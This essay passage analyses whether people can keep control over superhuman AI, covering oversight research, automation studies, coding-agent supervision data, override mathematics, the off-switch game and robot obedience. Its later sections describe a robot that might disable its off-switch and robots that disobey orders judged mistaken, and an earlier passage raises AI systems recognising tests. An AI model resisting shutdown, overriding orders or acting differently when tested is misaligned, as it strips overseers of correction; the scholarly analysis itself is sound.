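They could have done that because Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks for their quick, clear feedback, and scoring usually took less than ten minutes. When they withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, but much real research resembles this harder version. A laboratory may wait years to find out whether it picked a good research direction.

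When results come too late, evaluators often compare a model with human opinion. Anthropic built a test from experienced researchers' preferences between 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and estimates that human researchers agree with the test's answers 77% of the time. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares proposals that models write from the literature up to 2025 with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. By its measure, models match people in broad directions but fall far behind in concrete approaches. A proposal better than anything people would have thought of could score badly on either test, so people who can judge a system only by such comparisons will have trouble telling superhuman work from bad work.

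Choosing which problem to study is a separate skill, which Jaffe and Sherburn did not measure. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. For now, people may still be good at deciding what to study even when a system designs studies much better than they do.

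### The argument from comprehension

These cases suggest a general argument against Shneiderman's claim that automation and human control can both be high:

1. To control a system, people must notice when its results depart from their purposes.
2. To notice this, they must comprehend the work.
3. Superhuman work exceeds their comprehension.
4. So human control falls as a system's performance rises.

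People who want to preserve human control often accept that noticing problems depends on understanding the work. According to *Human-controllable AI*, people can intervene effectively only when they understand how an AI system makes its decisions. In *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, Erden (2025) starts from the same idea but concludes that AI is "inherently uncontrollable and unreliable, aside from its statistical guarantees", because engineers cannot take a neural network apart and modify its components as they could with most machines.

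Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes the most ambitious argument in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). He focuses on what he considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and argues that people cannot have both complete control over such a system and complete safety.

Yampolskiy illustrates the choice with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe opportunity. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a restroom and drives to the nearest rest stop. Under delegated control, it stops at a gym without waiting for an order, because it calculates that the passenger would benefit from a workout. He thinks that a machine that follows orders literally is unsafe,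 that a person who leaves everything to a wiser machine is not in control, and that the arrangements in between give up some safety and some control.

He seems to measure control here by how many decisions the passenger makes. If control is measured by outcomes instead, the passenger has more of it in a car that pulls over safely than in one that stops in front of a truck. The gym case is a loss of control by either measure.

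Yampolskiy's argument is stronger when he draws on mathematics from other fields. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who studied control in machines and living things, proved that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. Yampolskiy argues that people cannot model a superintelligence, so they cannot regulate one. He also cites a proof by Dean Foster and Peyton Young that, in some strategic situations, even perfectly rational agents cannot learn to predict one another from their observed actions alone. In the worst case, then, people could not predict what a superintelligence would do either by modeling it or by watching it.

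The theorem about regulators concerns the best possible regulator, so it is less damaging than it looks. A thermostat has no model of the weather or of people who leave windows open, yet it keeps a room comfortable by turning on the heat whenever the temperature drops too far. Yampolskiy himself quotes Ashby on regulators that respond to errors in this way. They can never eliminate error completely, because they need errors to respond to, but they can work well enough for most purposes. An overseer who corrects a system's mistakes works like the thermostat. This method suits mistakes that are visible, small and reversible, but it would not help against one that wiped out humanity, which is the kind Yampolskiy has in mind.

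Yampolskiy also concedes that people can fully control a simple program that plays tic-tac-toe. He thinks they could keep some control over a more advanced system by giving up some of its capability, and that such a system could still be very beneficial, with limited risk. But he rules out complete control with 100% certainty, and he considers anything less inadequate when human survival is at stake. Shneiderman's claim requires only a high degree of control, so it could be true even if Yampolskiy is right.

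### Noticing when something goes wrong

People can exercise some control without observing anything. A spending limit on a company card prevents a large fraud whether or not anyone reads the statements. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd expressed this mathematically in a result that Yampolskiy quotes. Each bit of information a controller gathers about a system can reduce the uncertainty about its state by at most one bit more than the controller could without that information. Some control is therefore possible with no observation, and a little observation can add only a little more.

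Limits set in advance rule out only the outcomes that somebody foresaw. A company with a spending limit on every card may still waste its whole budget on small, useless purchases. To get good results, not just avoid certain bad ones, people have to notice when things go wrong, so the claim that control requires noticing is nearly right.

### Controlling what nobody understands

The claim that noticing requires understanding is much weaker. Bakers used yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew it was alive. They judged the bread, kept the dough that rose well and threw out the rest. Doctors began prescribing aspirin around 1899 and could see their patients' fevers fall, but pharmacologists only worked out how it relieves pain and fever in the 1970s.

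Bakers and doctors knew whether the result was good without knowing what produced it. The argument from comprehension depends on treating these two kinds of knowledge as one. People need to be able to tell whether a result is right to notice a bad one, but when a system outperforms them, they most obviously fail to understand how it reached the result. The argument fails wherever people can judge a result without knowing how the system produced it.

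Aspirin also shows that control by results works badly when the harm is rare or has many possible causes. Doctors had been giving it to feverish children for decades before researchers in the early 1980s linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children recovering from infections such as flu. Hardly any of those doctors saw enough cases to notice a pattern.

Philosophers have asked a related question about computer simulations, which scientists rely on without being able to follow. Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know everything about it that bears on whether to believe its result. It is essentially opaque if people, by their nature, could never know all this. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) distinguishes two ways this can happen. A computer may generate and discard the steps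 too quickly for anyone to see them, or a person may have a record of every step but be unable to check them all. By this standard, most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to people. Scientists could not use weather forecasts if they had to check every step before believing a result.

Durán and Formanek think scientists can justifiably believe a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it tends to produce true results. They call this view computational reliabilism. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who observed that a good cup of coffee from a reliable espresso machine makes it likely that the next cup will be good too, while a good cup from an unreliable machine is just luck. The drinker does not need to know how the machine works, but does need grounds for thinking it reliable. For simulations, Durán and Formanek describe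 four:

- Engineers verify that the program solves its equations correctly, and validate it by comparing its results with measurements.
- Researchers build several different models and see whether they agree. One group compared two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy, one of which represented individual people while the other divided the population into cells on a map.
- The simulation, or the methods behind it, have a history of successes and failures.
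- Experts judge the simulation, although Durán and Formanek consider this rather weak evidence by itself.

They also want grounds for trusting each of these checks, and admit that they cannot say where the chain of reasons ends. Still, scientists use such methods every day, and overseers could use them to gain considerable control over a system whose workings they do not understand. An overseer can test several systems, use the one that does best, monitor its results and replace it if they get worse. Erden mentions statistical guarantees only as an exception, but for many purposes they are most of what people need.

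A track record supports trust only in similar situations, as Durán and Formanek recognize. Google Flu Trends had a good record until people's search habits changed. A superhuman system is often most valuable for problems that nobody has solved before, where past cases are the poorest guide. AlphaZero has had a long run of victories but may still play badly in some positions. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, cites evidence that small changes designed to cause mistakes may mislead it.

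A system's record is even weaker evidence if the system behaves differently when tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that fully turned on the pollution controls only when it detected a laboratory emissions test. The cars passed their tests for years before researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust on the road and found far more nitrogen oxides than in the laboratory. The researchers did not need to understand the software, but they needed a test it could not recognize. Overseers of an advanced AI system may also need such a test, which will be hard to design if the system is better than they are at telling tests from ordinary use.

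### Teaching grandmasters

If people could learn how a superhuman system works, they would depend less on its track record. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could read many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's neural network, although it had not been trained on human games. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people did not have, and tried to teach them to some of the best players in the world.

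AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations of the game. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with others it had considered, and searched the network's internal activity for patterns that were stronger along the preferred one. They treated each pattern as a candidate concept and applied two filters. The first kept only concepts that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero had not learned but could learn from examples, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second kept only concepts that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest. Fewer than 2 in 100 candidates passed both filters, but this doesn't mean that people could not learn the others. Some of the rejected concepts were ideas that players already had, or patterns that applied to a single position.

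Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first solved puzzles based on three or four of the new concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them in words or told them which concept a puzzle illustrated.

| Grandmaster | Puzzles solved before | Puzzles solved after |
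|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The four grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and did worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, because there were only four players and the puzzles varied in difficulty. The lesson may also have just encouraged the players to look for strange moves. All four got the lesson, so there was no comparison group.

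The study is good evidence that people can understand some superhuman play. It is weaker evidence that people could oversee AlphaZero. A solution counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so a grandmaster who found a better move would have lost the point. An overseer has to recognize when the system is wrong, and the study did not test that. Even after the lesson, these players missed more than half of the puzzles.

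Superhuman work can also consist entirely of familiar ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the solutions that AI models submitted in their experiments, and it found no component missing from the published literature. In the more successful runs, most solutions combined known methods in a new way. An expert could probably have understood nearly every experiment Opus 5.5 proposed, but would still have been worse at choosing which to run next.

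Experts could also see faults in the models' work. The strongest human researchers first measured how much their results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, did about as well as the experts or better, but it rarely repeated an experiment to measure this variation. An overseer who knew this could tell the model to repeat its experiments, and might improve its research even though it was the better researcher overall.

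### When control does fall

The argument from comprehension therefore shows only that people lose control over a system's work to the extent that they have no way to tell, in time to correct it, whether the work serves their purposes. It does not show that control must fall as the system's performance improves.

Overseers can also struggle to judge the work of poor performers. Officials would find the thirty-year plan just as hard to judge if a committee of mediocre economists had written it. But better performance makes the problem more common, because people give capable systems longer and harder tasks, and have less reason to check them as their record improves. New ways of checking can reduce this problem. Computers can already check mathematical proofs that no person can follow, and AI systems that criticize one another's work may help people judge other kinds of results.

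Where no such method exists, officials can still choose the plan's goals, forbid some measures and refuse to carry out the plan. That would give them real control over what the system may do, but very little over how well it serves them.

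## What operators lose as automation increases

People who run power plants or fly airliners can usually refuse a machine's plan, or switch off the automation and do the job themselves. Since the 1970s, psychologists and engineers have tested how well people take over after a machine has done the work for a while. If people perform worse when the machine has been doing more of the work, then more automation reduces human control in practice, even though the manual controls are still there.

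### The supervisor's five tasks

Thomas Sheridan, who devised the ten-level scale with William Verplank, studied what he called supervisory control. A person gives instructions to a computer, and the computer runs the process through its own sensors and motors. Sheridan divided the supervisor's job into five tasks. In a factory that makes dye in batches, they might look like this:

- Planning: the operator decides which dye to make and how hot the tank may get.
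- Teaching: the operator enters the recipe and the limits into the computer.
- Monitoring: the operator watches the temperature and pressure to see whether the batch is going as intended.
- Intervening: if the tank overheats, the operator changes the settings or opens a cooling valve by hand.
- Learning: the operator studies the records of the batch to improve the next one.

Planning and teaching come before the batch starts, and much of the learning comes after it ends, so the operator can usually take time over them. Monitoring and intervening have to keep pace with the process, and most of the research on what operators lose is about these two roles.

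### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers who consider operators unreliable try to eliminate them, but still leave operators the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. When an operator has to take over, something unusual has probably gone wrong, so taking over requires more skill than routine operation. Bainbridge argued that automation also takes away what operators need to take over.

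Operators lose manual skills they don't use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects too far and sends the process swinging around the target. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner when taking over. If the process then behaves oddly, the operator will struggle to tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was a mistake.

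Operators' knowledge of the plant also fades. They learn how it behaves by trying things and seeing what happens, and they recall best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never have had that practice.

Even a skilled and knowledgeable operator needs to know the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who must respond to an alarm at once doesn't have that time and has to act on very little information.

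People can't keep up constant watching, though it would help. Bainbridge cited studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms are better, but somebody has to notice when they fail. Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is out of control.

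The most serious irony Bainbridge describes is that engineers install a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well, which she called an "impossible task". If the computer weighs more factors, faster and more precisely, the operator cannot check each decision in time and can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable. And if the company bought the computer because human judgment was not good enough, the operator's disagreement is weak evidence that the computer is wrong.

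That claim is too strong when the operator can judge the result, such as the color of the dye, but it is closer to the truth when the result comes too late to act on, such as the tank exploding.

Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practice on a simulator. She admitted that nobody can simulate a fault nobody has thought of, but said operators can practice solving unfamiliar problems. She knew of one automated plant where the operators would switch to manual control at night unless managers were present, perhaps to keep in practice.

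Bainbridge's remedies have drawbacks. If operators must follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to work by methods and at a speed that they can follow, even when better methods exist, so preserving control means giving up some performance. Operators of very reliable automation also need more training, because they get almost no practice on the job. Bainbridge thought that the most successful systems might therefore need the most training.

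### Eighteen experiments

Bainbridge gave few measurements of how much operators lose. Researchers who later tried to measure this loss expected more automation to improve performance while the automation works and worsen it when the automation fails. They called this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In 2020, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defended this prediction in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, drawing on their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments.

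To combine experiments on very different tasks, the meta-analysis ranked each experiment's conditions by degree of automation, with manual work at zero. A condition ranked higher if the machine did more within one of the four stages of a task, or if it took on a later stage. For example, a medical system that recommends a treatment ranks above one that only suggests a diagnosis. The meta-analysis also ranked the conditions' results, counting two as tied unless they differed significantly.

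They then calculated a rank correlation, Kendall's tau, for each experiment. Tau is 1 if every increase in automation came with a better result, −1 if every increase came with a worse result, and 0 if neither tendency prevailed. The table gives the averages.

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
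| Performance after a return to manual work | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

Situation awareness is a person's understanding of what the system is doing and what it is likely to do next. All four averages fit the lumberjack effect, since a negative correlation with workload means people found the work easier with more automation. But the averages measure only how consistently more automation went with better or worse results, not how large the differences were, so a slight drop in performance would count the same as a disastrous one.

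People often lost something as automation increased, but results also varied between individual experiments. In the nine experiments where people returned to manual work, they did worse after more automation in five and better in one, and there was almost no relationship in three. Situation awareness fell as automation increased in five experiments, rose in two and showed no relationship in four.

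The loss seemed greatest when the machine went from analysis to choosing the action. In the six experiments that included this change, the degree of automation had an average correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a return to manual work. The researchers think that choosing actions keeps people aware of the situation, so they advise designers to leave people some part in the choice wherever they might have to take over. The explanation is plausible, but the −0.90 is weak evidence because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a return to manual work, and the same team ran both.

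If the boundary is real, designers can automate the gathering and analysis of information with less loss of human control. This would support Shneiderman's case, but less so for the systems that most challenge it, such as chess programs and coding agents, which people want largely because they are good at choosing what to do.

Another weakness, which Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out in 2018 in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, is that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Three of those four measured situation awareness, and none found that it changed with automation. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, measured a return to manual work, and it found no effect there either. These results are weak too, because one of the four experiments had six participants and another had three in each condition, and experiments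 that small can easily miss a real loss.

### A stuck valve in a simulated reactor

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) analyzed a 2002 experiment conducted in a more realistic setting, a full simulator of a nuclear control room. Eight licensed crews of three each went through four scenarios. They followed the operating procedures by hand in one scenario, and a computer did increasing amounts of this work for them in the others.

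Each scenario began with a test of the valves that relieve pressure in the reactor. One valve stuck open, the computer could not go on to its next step, and the crew had to close a second valve to block the leak. A disturbance then occurred, such as a leak in the turbine hall, and the reactor shut down automatically. The shutdown set off the pressure relief system again, so the crew had to deal with the stuck valve quickly to avoid losing coolant.

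With more automation, the crews' situation awareness rose, but there was no measurable change in their workload or in how well they handled the failure. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying the lumberjack effect to complex work.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the study was not a proper test, mainly because the failure was in a valve, not in the support system. Similarly, a flat tire wouldn't test whether drivers depend too much on satellite navigation, because a better navigation system doesn't make them worse at changing a wheel. A critic who joined the dispute in 2024 largely accepted the other objections but rejected this one, because real automation often fails when something it relies on breaks. On the 737 MAX, for instance, the software received false readings from a sensor. The crews' experience is therefore relevant to many real failures,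 but it doesn't show how they would have managed if the support system had given them wrong instructions or stopped working.

The study also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether automation had brought a benefit to weigh against any loss. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a set of 2018 slides by Jamieson and Skraaning, describes an earlier experiment that did measure it, in a simulator belonging to the French utility EDF. Automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no effect on performance during failures, on workload or on situation awareness. However, most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators. Participants also worked alone instead of in crews and could ignore the automated procedures.

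Wickens and colleagues also doubted that eight crews were enough to reveal a difference in how well people handled the failure. In response, *The Harder They Fall* (2020) added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning still found no effect on response time or task performance, and they calculated that the larger dataset had a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they were looking for. This answers much of the concern about sample size, but more data of the same kind can't resolve the objection about the valve.

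The finding on situation awareness is harder to defend. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' ratings. As Wickens and colleagues pointed out, an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that nobody has a well-validated measure for this kind of work. That may be true, but it does not make their measure a good one.

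The operators themselves reported more trouble staying in touch with the process as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning give this little weight, since the operators may have disliked an unfamiliar system. People can misjudge their own awareness. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a Macquarie University study in which drivers using automation overestimated their awareness and recognized hazards more slowly than people driving actively. But those drivers were too confident, while the nuclear operators were reporting a problem, which is a reason to take them more seriously.

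In the latest exchange, in 2024, a journal published 15 commentaries on an article by Jamieson and Skraaning about how automation fails. One critic cited a list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents. In more than half of them, the pilots had lost track of what was happening. These cases show that professionals can lose awareness outside the laboratory, but not that more automation makes this more likely, because the list omits flights on which automation prevented an accident.

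Another commentator noted that crews who face a stuck valve in every scenario may come to expect one, whereas operators on the job may see only one failure in years. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the crews had not simply learned how to handle the valve, because their responses varied widely and some never found the solution.

Neither side has conceded, but the exchange produced some agreement. Jamieson and Skraaning had complained that experiments nearly always use one kind of failure, in which the automation suddenly stops for no apparent reason. Nobody defended this practice as realistic in the 15 commentaries. The laboratory results may therefore be weak evidence about subtler failures, such as a system that keeps working on false information. For now, the lumberjack effect is best treated as a common tendency, and nobody has shown that experienced crews must lose control as automation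 increases.

### People supervising coding agents

Most AI users have had much less training than a nuclear crew. In *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, Pak (2026) notes that researchers established the lumberjack effect in trained operators with narrowly defined tasks, while nearly a billion people now use generative AI for almost anything. Pak considers it an open question whether the effect will be weaker, stronger or different for these users.

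Coding agents offer some early evidence, because companies can record how people supervise them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without asking in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

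Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages. Anthropic interprets the difference as a change of strategy, from checking each action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

The technology news site The Decoder was less impressed, emphasizing that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the data, since the rate nearly doubled but nobody interrupted about nine turns in ten, either because the agent was doing well or because nobody was watching.

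Anthropic's own staff showed the opposite trend over time. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Aghion and Tirole's model would predict this, since a principal has less reason to check an agent who is usually right. People also seem to supervise complex work less closely. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones.

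By August 2026, Anthropic had decided that asking Claude Code users for permission was not working. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. Most requests were probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users were careless. To find out whether people were paying attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

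Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. This looks like the decline in attention that Bainbridge described, although the testers were in a practice environment and might have been more careful with their own code. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught only six that the check missed, so adding their reviews would have raised the total to just under 90%.

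Anthropic made the automated check the default for most individual users and small teams. It lets safe actions through and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Users therefore have to review commands in the most troublesome sessions after having had little recent practice, which is the arrangement Bainbridge warned about.

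### Do fewer approvals mean less control?

Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions individually than beginners do. But approving actions without reading them does almost nothing to get users the outcome they want, so those who watch the work instead may lose no control and may gain some.

Whether experienced users gain any control depends on whether they interrupt the agent at the right moments. Anthropic measured how often people interrupted, but not what they missed. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, which suggests that many users were steering it. Another 17% occurred because the agent was slow or doing too much. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Since the figures combine all sessions, they don't show whether people interrupted in the same sessions that they let run without approval.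 Researchers could measure what experienced users miss by planting errors in long, unsupervised sessions and counting how many they catch.

People approve an action before it happens, but they usually interrupt an agent after it has started working. Interrupting is enough when the agent has changed a draft, because the user can undo the change, but it is too late when the agent has deleted a customer database. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its programming interface are irreversible. It makes sense to let agents do reversible work without approval and to save approvals, or automatic blocks, for irreversible actions.

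People also seem to pay more attention when there is something worth deciding. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans for a whole piece of work, compared with 3% of single actions. In Sheridan's terms, they supervise more through planning and less through monitoring. A plan lets them say what they want, which they know better than the agent does, while to approve a command they have to judge a technical detail in the middle of other work.

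In software, approving fewer of an agent's actions probably doesn't reduce users' control much, and users who spend the time they save on plans and tests may have more control than before. But Anthropic cautions that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can run the code and see whether it works. In medicine or law, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it, so a user who stops approving actions may have no good way to tell when to interrupt.

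### When nobody can take over

In nearly all of this research, a person can do the job if the machine fails. The nuclear crews could close the second valve by hand, and a programmer can usually repair an agent's code, though perhaps slowly. The experiments on returning to manual work measure how much worse people become at tasks they can do.

When a system is superhuman at a task, taking over from it makes the result worse even if people have lost no skill. A grandmaster who takes over from AlphaZero mid-game may be in perfect practice and can see the whole board, but will still probably play the rest of the game worse than AlphaZero would have. More training would not close the gap. Sometimes the worse result is acceptable. For example, a laboratory whose AI system fails can go back to experiments that its own scientists choose, and make slower progress. But taking over is no use if people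 cannot do the task at all, or cannot do it in time.

Bainbridge considered nuclear reactors in which a failure can develop within a few seconds, too fast for any operator to respond. She thought these reactors needed a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of a failure would be unacceptable, she thought they should not build the reactor.

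## When overriding a better performer helps

People who could never do a superhuman system's job can still reject some of its answers. An override replaces or blocks a system's output based on a person's judgment. Overrides can fix the errors that even the best performer makes, but people also override correct answers, and a very accurate system produces many more correct answers than errors.

### The break-even rule

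Take a yes-or-no task, such as deciding whether a scan shows a tumor. A machine gives the right answer with probability p. A person reviews every answer and overrides a fraction h of the machine's errors and a fraction f of its correct answers. Because only two answers are possible, overriding an error always corrects it, and overriding a correct answer always spoils it. The corrections add h(1−p) to the accuracy and the spoiled answers subtract fp, so the total change is

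h(1−p) − fp.

This is above zero only if

h/f > p/(1−p).

If the machine is right 90% of the time, p/(1−p) is 9, so the person must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. If the machine is right 99% of the time, the person must be more than 99 times as likely.

Suppose a machine is right 99% of the time, and a careful reviewer catches half of its errors while overriding only 2% of its correct answers. In 10,000 cases, the reviewer fixes 50 of the machine's 100 errors but makes 198 of its 9,900 correct answers wrong. Accuracy falls from 99% to 97.52%. The same reviewer would raise accuracy if the machine were right only 90% of the time.

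| Machine's accuracy | Break-even ratio of h to f | Largest share of correct answers a person can override and still help, if they catch half the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 9 | 5.6% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.5% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 0.05% |

A person who overrides the machine at every disagreement usually does harm unless they are more accurate than it is. If their own answers are right with probability q, whether or not the machine is right, then h is q and f is 1−q, and overriding helps only if q is greater than p. A less accurate person has to override selectively. For example, a radiologist who misreads one scan in ten may still be certain that the software has mistaken a surgical clip for a tumor, and can override that answer while accepting the rest.

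The rule treats all errors as equally bad. If missing a tumor is 20 times as bad as a false alarm and the machine is right 99% of the time, a doctor needs a ratio of only about 5 to justify changing "no tumor" to "tumor", but 1,980 to justify changing "tumor" to "no tumor".

Few organizations know h and f for their own staff. With a machine that is right 99% of the time, a hospital would need about 10,000 cases with known answers to see how people handle 100 errors. The figures may also get worse as people lose practice.

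### The off-switch game

A machine that serves people faces the same choice from the other side, because it can act at once or give a person the chance to stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modeled this choice. Their robot is considering an action that would be worth some amount U to a person. The person knows U, but the robot has only an estimate. The robot aims to do what is best for the person, and it has three options:

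- It can act at once, perhaps by disabling its off-switch, and the person gets U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth zero.
- It can propose the action and wait, and the person either allows it or switches the robot off.

If the person never makes a mistake, waiting for their decision is never worse than the alternatives, because the person allows good actions and stops bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot then has no reason to disable its off switch. If the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, it has a reason to keep the switch.

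People do make mistakes, and some numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Deferring to a perfect judge is worth 6, because the bad actions never happen. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability ε, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1−ε) − 0.4 × 10 × ε = 6 − 10ε.

Deferring is better than acting, which is worth 2, as long as ε is below 0.4, so even a person who is wrong a third of the time is worth asking. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10ε, so deferring is better only if the person is wrong less than 5% of the time.

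These thresholds are instances of the break-even rule. A person who errs with probability ε stops a fraction 1−ε of the bad actions and a fraction ε of the good ones. Substituting these for h and f gives ε < 1−p, so the person must err less often than the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has a fairly good model of what it should do and the toddler would be a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off-switch.

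Deferring to a person is more attractive when rare failures are disastrous. If the action with a 95% chance of going well loses 100 instead of 10 when it goes wrong, the expected value of acting is only 4.5, and deferring is better unless the person is wrong more than about a third of the time.

All of this depends on how accurately the robot estimates its own chance of being right. Suppose a person errs 10% of the time, and the robot is 95% sure of an action that has a 60% chance of being good. The robot will act without deferring and produce an average value of 2, when deferring would have produced 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore want designers to represent a machine's uncertainty accurately, since an overconfident machine will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also proves that, when the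 person is imperfect, a robot will leave its off switch enabled only if it has some uncertainty.

Uncertainty about what people want is a weak safeguard for a superhuman system, because a machine has less reason to defer to people as it becomes justifiably more certain of what they want. Engineers can keep an off switch out of the machine's reach whatever its incentives, but the off-switch game shows that a well-meaning machine might have a reason to resist being switched off.

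### Orders that a robot should not follow

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) replaces the off-switch with a series of orders. At each step, a person gives a robot an order and the robot decides whether to comply. The person knows what they want but sometimes gives an order that doesn't serve it. An obedient robot follows every order, including the mistaken ones. Another robot treats each order as evidence of what the person wants and takes the action that looks best given all the orders so far.

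Milli and colleagues proved that, if a person is imperfect, a robot that makes the best use of their orders as evidence of what they want gets better results on average than an obedient robot. It must sometimes disobey to do this, and in the long run it follows only the orders that were right. The person gets more of what they want even though they make fewer of the decisions, as a driver does with anti-lock brakes.

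The proof assumes that the robot can represent everything the person cares about. A shopping robot might know about price and delivery time but have no concept of working conditions. If its owner orders expensive coffee from a cooperative, the robot takes this for a mistake and buys a cheaper brand. In simulations, robots that lacked some relevant considerations obeyed too rarely and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant considerations obeyed more often than they needed to, but still did better than those that always obeyed.

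Milli and colleagues suggest a way to test whether a robot's model is missing considerations. The robot obeys its first few orders regardless, and checks whether any preferences it can represent would make each order sensible. If many of the orders fail this check, its model is probably incomplete, and it should keep obeying. They think robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are better.

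### When people have the final say

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment compared people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The paper expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores measured in standard deviations.

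| Comparison | Average difference (g) |
|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same comparison, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same comparison, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

In more than 95% of the combined human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results mostly show how well people override AI. AI helped people, but where the AI was the better performer, human involvement made the results worse than the AI's alone.

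Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves. In one experiment they describe, participants used the same interface for several tasks, and the AI was right 73% of the time on two of them. Participants who tried to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Participants who identified birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. To get from 73% to 90%, they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors.

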